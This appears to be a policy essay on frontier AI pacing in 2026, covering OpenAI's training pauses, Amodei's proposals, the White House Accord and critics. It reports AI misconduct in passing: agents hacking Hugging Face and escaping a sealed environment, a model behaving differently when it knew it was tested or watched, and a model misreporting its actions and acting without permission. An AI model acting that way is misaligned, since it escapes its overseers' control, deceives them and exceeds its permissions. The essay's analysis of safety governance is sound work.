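The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing* reports that on 7 August OpenAI suspended all work on Astra, an unreleased model, until stricter security requirements were met. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff tried smaller ones. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes Altman as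 saying that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime."

The pause followed partly from a rule OpenAI had written in advance. Early evidence suggested that Astra might cross the "critical" threshold for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, which required stronger security. This counts in favour of published frameworks, since one helped to delay work at a company under commercial pressure.

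But the pause was narrow. OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon, and it began training a significantly more powerful one on 28 August. It then released Astra even though outside testers had told it they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that the testers had difficulty because Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it.

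OpenAI paused again on 20 September, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent training in a supposedly sealed environment reached a public chatbot. It restarted on 1 October with no access to the live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The precaution was overdue, because OpenAI had kept a few connections open after the Hugging Face attack for purposes such as logging. When it had its own AI agents attack those connections, the agents found flaws in nearly every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

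Around the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to proceed without permission. Altman described the cancellation as a normal product decision, and customers might well have disliked such a model. Still, by November OpenAI was describing all these steps as "pacing" in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and it acknowledged there that its new requirements slowed its releases.

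OpenAI was still among the leading developers in late November. A company can evidently stop part of its work for a few weeks without dropping out of the race, though none has tried stopping for six months.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a group of AI agents pursuing a goal with what he considered fanatical devotion. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought that if researchers spent even one or two extra years on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

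His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside examiners lasting access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its promises, report incidents and study how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this alone and has begun doing it. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.
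2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This depends on rivals and on governments, because some such agreements are, in Amodei's words, "legally challenging". By early 2027 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body, provisionally the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.
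3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

The step Anthropic took alone, bringing in an evaluator, thus does not slow development. An evaluator can report how fast a company is moving, and without such a report rivals have no reason to believe in a slowdown. In September, Amodei made every measure that would slow development conditional on others.

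Rivals replied warmly but briefly. Altman agreed on the need for pacing, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Neither endorsed the whole plan. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a collection of news and comment hostile to Anthropic, reports that Zuckerberg wanted companies to police themselves, without anybody's permission and without a cartel. The concern about a cartel points to a real obstacle, since competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less. Trump and the Chinese government both rejected the proposal, for opposite reasons.

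### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Nadella attended but didn't sign.

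The one-page agreement asks each company for four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking outside systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

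The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law.

Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The comparison is fair with respect to outside checking, although an auditor who visits to test the controls sees much less than one who works inside the company every day. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four layers limits how fast anyone improves their models.

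The accord got Meta and xAI, which had some of the weakest safety grades among American developers, to accept outside evaluation in principle. Amodei's essay may have helped, but the summer's hacking incidents had alarmed people well before he wrote it.

Anthropic's call for restraint became harder to believe after its "second place" remark. The remark also fits badly with Amodei's later statement that the race to the top can work for a company that isn't leading.

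### The proposed law

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei moved from what companies should agree to what Congress should require. He proposed five principles for a law covering frontier developers but not smaller companies, and described what Anthropic was already doing. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out both in detail:

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does without it |
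|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and reports of serious incidents | Assesses risk before more powerful training runs |
| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases, training and internal use | Works voluntarily with METR and the British and American government institutes |
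| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's at every frontier company | Has begun giving this access |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model may help build the next one | Is trying a wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | Power to block models that pass set levels of ability without matching safety | Has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks |

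The fourth principle is meant to keep people involved in AI research. Amodei distinguishes using AI as a helper from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. During the wait, researchers would have time to study the new model, and developers could use it for safety work but not to make the next model more capable.

If AI eventually made every other stage of development instantaneous, a 90-day wait would allow only four generations of models a year, a 60-day wait six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait 26. Today the other stages take months, so a 14-day wait slows Anthropic only slightly. The wait also limits how often models can improve each other but not how large each improvement is, so Amodei also needs the fifth principle. The wait covers only models much more capable than earlier ones, so a company might avoid it by improving in many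 small steps unless the agency watched for that.

Amodei leaves the levels of ability in the fifth principle for an expert agency such as CAISI to set. He prefers these levels to limits on computing power. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI's development, defines pacing in much the same way, as moderating when AIs above a given level of ability come into existence in a given jurisdiction. The group's earlier plan put an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks that starting at home may be better.

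Altman and Brockman published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei published his. They want to limit how far superintelligent systems may surpass human abilities, and society could raise that limit as safety methods improve. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what humans could understand. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the model.

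OpenAI suggests measuring ability largely by perplexity, though Pachocki acknowledges that companies' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Both companies now accept that some models should be delayed until safeguards improve. Amodei would let a regulator impose the delay, while OpenAI relies on standards the companies share.

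### The draft bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill became public in October. It would have overridden parts of state law, and in Calvin's view it would have left the federal government little power to block a model.

*Part 2* takes the opposite position on both points. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every AI regulation, and he wants regulators to be able to stop a release, a training run or a model's use inside the company.

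Diario TI reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, thinks Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight whatever its essays propose. The October draft supports his view. *Part 2* came later, so Anthropic may have changed its position, but the essay is not a bill that legislators can vote on.

### What the companies were doing meanwhile

| Month | Calls and restraint | Releases, training and money |
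|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic expects to pause if others verifiably do | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| July | Employees ask for tools to pace AI | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| August | OpenAI halts some training for two weeks | OpenAI starts training a much stronger model |
| September | Amodei calls for pacing; OpenAI halts training again; six executives sign the accord | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
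| October | Anthropic discloses a delay to its next large training run | Google begins releasing Gemini 4 models |
| November | Amodei and OpenAI propose limits | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, then sells shares to the public |

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later, during its own pause in frontier training. Dianne Penn, who manages products for Anthropic's research, defended the company's releases by telling CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training or progress.

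A release is also weaker evidence of bad faith than a new training run, because it sells abilities that already exist rather than creating new ones. But a company that releases at full speed still adds to the competitive pressure it complains about, since each release gives rivals something to beat and brings in money for the next model.

The companies' spending and fundraising suggest faster development. Anthropic made the huge computing deals that Calvin listed, and xAI raised $20 billion to build infrastructure faster. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's share offering on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, the most on record, and that its prospectus described a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases as essential to staying at the frontier. Eleven days later, Amodei asked Congress for speed limits. He can argue that a law would also bind competitors, so investors would lose less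 than if Anthropic slowed alone, but Anthropic had just sold those investors shares on a plan for continuous releases.

Anthropic's clearest sacrifice was delaying its next model. It moved the start of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company used the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following.

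Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay. Some of that research could improve the eventual model and so recover part of the lost time. Amodei also presents all his company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

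### Was 2023 too early?

In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause for six months. Amodei writes that the question was always "What would you do with the extra time?" He still thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could have learned little from the models of the time.

One answer is that they could have spent it learning to coordinate. In 2023 two researchers at GovAI, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for doing so:

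1. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous ability and prepare safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the safeguards meet an agreed standard.

A scheme like this needs shared tests, a trusted way to report failures and permission from competition authorities. These take time to arrange, but they don't require a model as capable as those of 2026. Anthropic researchers Favaro and Clark wrote in June that the world took decades to build the inspections and trust behind its arms treaties, and that "We don't have that long." In the same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If institutions are that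 slow, people should start pressing them to act long before an emergency.

This is a good argument for having started to prepare in 2023, but a weaker one for having stopped training then, because companies could have designed inspections and tests while they kept building. A pause would have helped mainly by delaying later models, giving the institutions six more months to form before AI began to speed up its own development. But developers might have made up some or all of the lost time afterwards with better chips.

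There was also little fear in 2023. Altman, Amodei and OpenAI all cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for slowing or wanting to, and nothing comparable had happened in 2023. Governments might have ignored a plan for coordinated pauses until something went visibly wrong, but they would then have had a plan to use. Instead, the employees were still asking for somebody to develop one in their letter of July 2026.

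### A sincere condition or an excuse?

A company can honestly want everyone to stop while refusing to stop alone. Suppose it believes that a pause by all the leading developers would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, but that if it paused alone, the risk would fall only to 19% and it would lose its lead. It may think a one-point reduction too small to justify losing its lead, but still support a joint pause that would cut the risk by ten points without anyone falling behind.

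A company with no wish to stop can also say "We would pause if they did", as long as it expects the others to keep going, so the statement by itself is almost no evidence of the company's intentions. The company's estimate of what a lone pause would achieve may also be self-serving. In Gan's model, for example, a lone near-stop has about a quarter of the benefit of a joint one.

An outsider can learn more from whether Anthropic works to bring about the condition it set for a slowdown. The company has let evaluators in and promised research on verification, both of which make a joint pause more feasible. But its October draft bill would have made one kind of binding restraint less likely.

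A company also gives others something to hold it to if it names the rivals, the measurements and the length of the pause in advance. Favaro and Clark named none of these, and *Part 2* gives no figures for the levels of ability that would trigger a halt. The 60-to-90-day wait is the most specific term Amodei has offered.

OpenAI's pauses gave Anthropic a chance to respond to a rival's restraint. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back its strongest models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or somebody else caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. By then Google had begun to release its Gemini 4 models, so one of Mowshowitz's exceptions may already have applied. Anthropic did postpone its training run that autumn, but it didn't present the delay as a response to OpenAI's pauses.

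Even when a company does pause, it is hard for outsiders to tell why. When OpenAI paused frontier model training in August, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) reported online suspicions that "safety" could become the standard explanation for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI's commercial position gave these suspicions some support. Its revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and investors were disappointed that it trailed Anthropic. In November, critics similarly accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and calling the delay restraint.

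Anthropic has a partial defence. Its prospectus disclosed the postponement in late October, a month before Amodei's essay. Companies risk being sued if they mislead investors in a prospectus, so the delay was very probably real and already under way. But the prospectus gave protection against theft as the reason, and the claim that the delay also helped to pace the industry came later. An embedded evaluator could settle questions like this by confirming that a model was ready to train and that the company held it back.

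### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is sincere but still the wrong person to decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. He also thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them whenever they get in its way.

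Karpf's best argument is that the evaluators would have trouble staying independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asks who would pay an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator paid by the company's backers isn't independent, and that one who earns a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

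METR's experience partly supports him. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative about how fast the company was progressing, so readers had to take METR's conclusion that progress had sped up largely on trust. But METR could still publish that conclusion, which an evaluator wholly under the company's control might not have done.

Karpf is less persuasive when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay already called on governments to require evaluators everywhere, and *Part 2* argues that voluntary rules are not enough, because one company that ignores them could endanger everyone. Amodei wants AI rules to be compulsory, like those for aircraft and medicines. Karpf's description fits the White House Accord and OpenAI's proposal much better.

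Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, criticizes the plan from the other side. He wrote that Amodei discussed aligning AI at length but never addressed how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to write the rules and use them to keep newcomers out. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly answers this objection, although a newcomer that caught up with the frontier would face the full cost of compliance.

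Karpf and Le Pogam agree that Anthropic shouldn't write the rules, and the wait between models is a useful test of how far it has written them to suit itself. Most of the five principles would require competitors to do what Anthropic already does, but a 60-to-90-day wait would make Anthropic wait four to six times as long as it has tried. It would also burden the leading company most, whichever that was.
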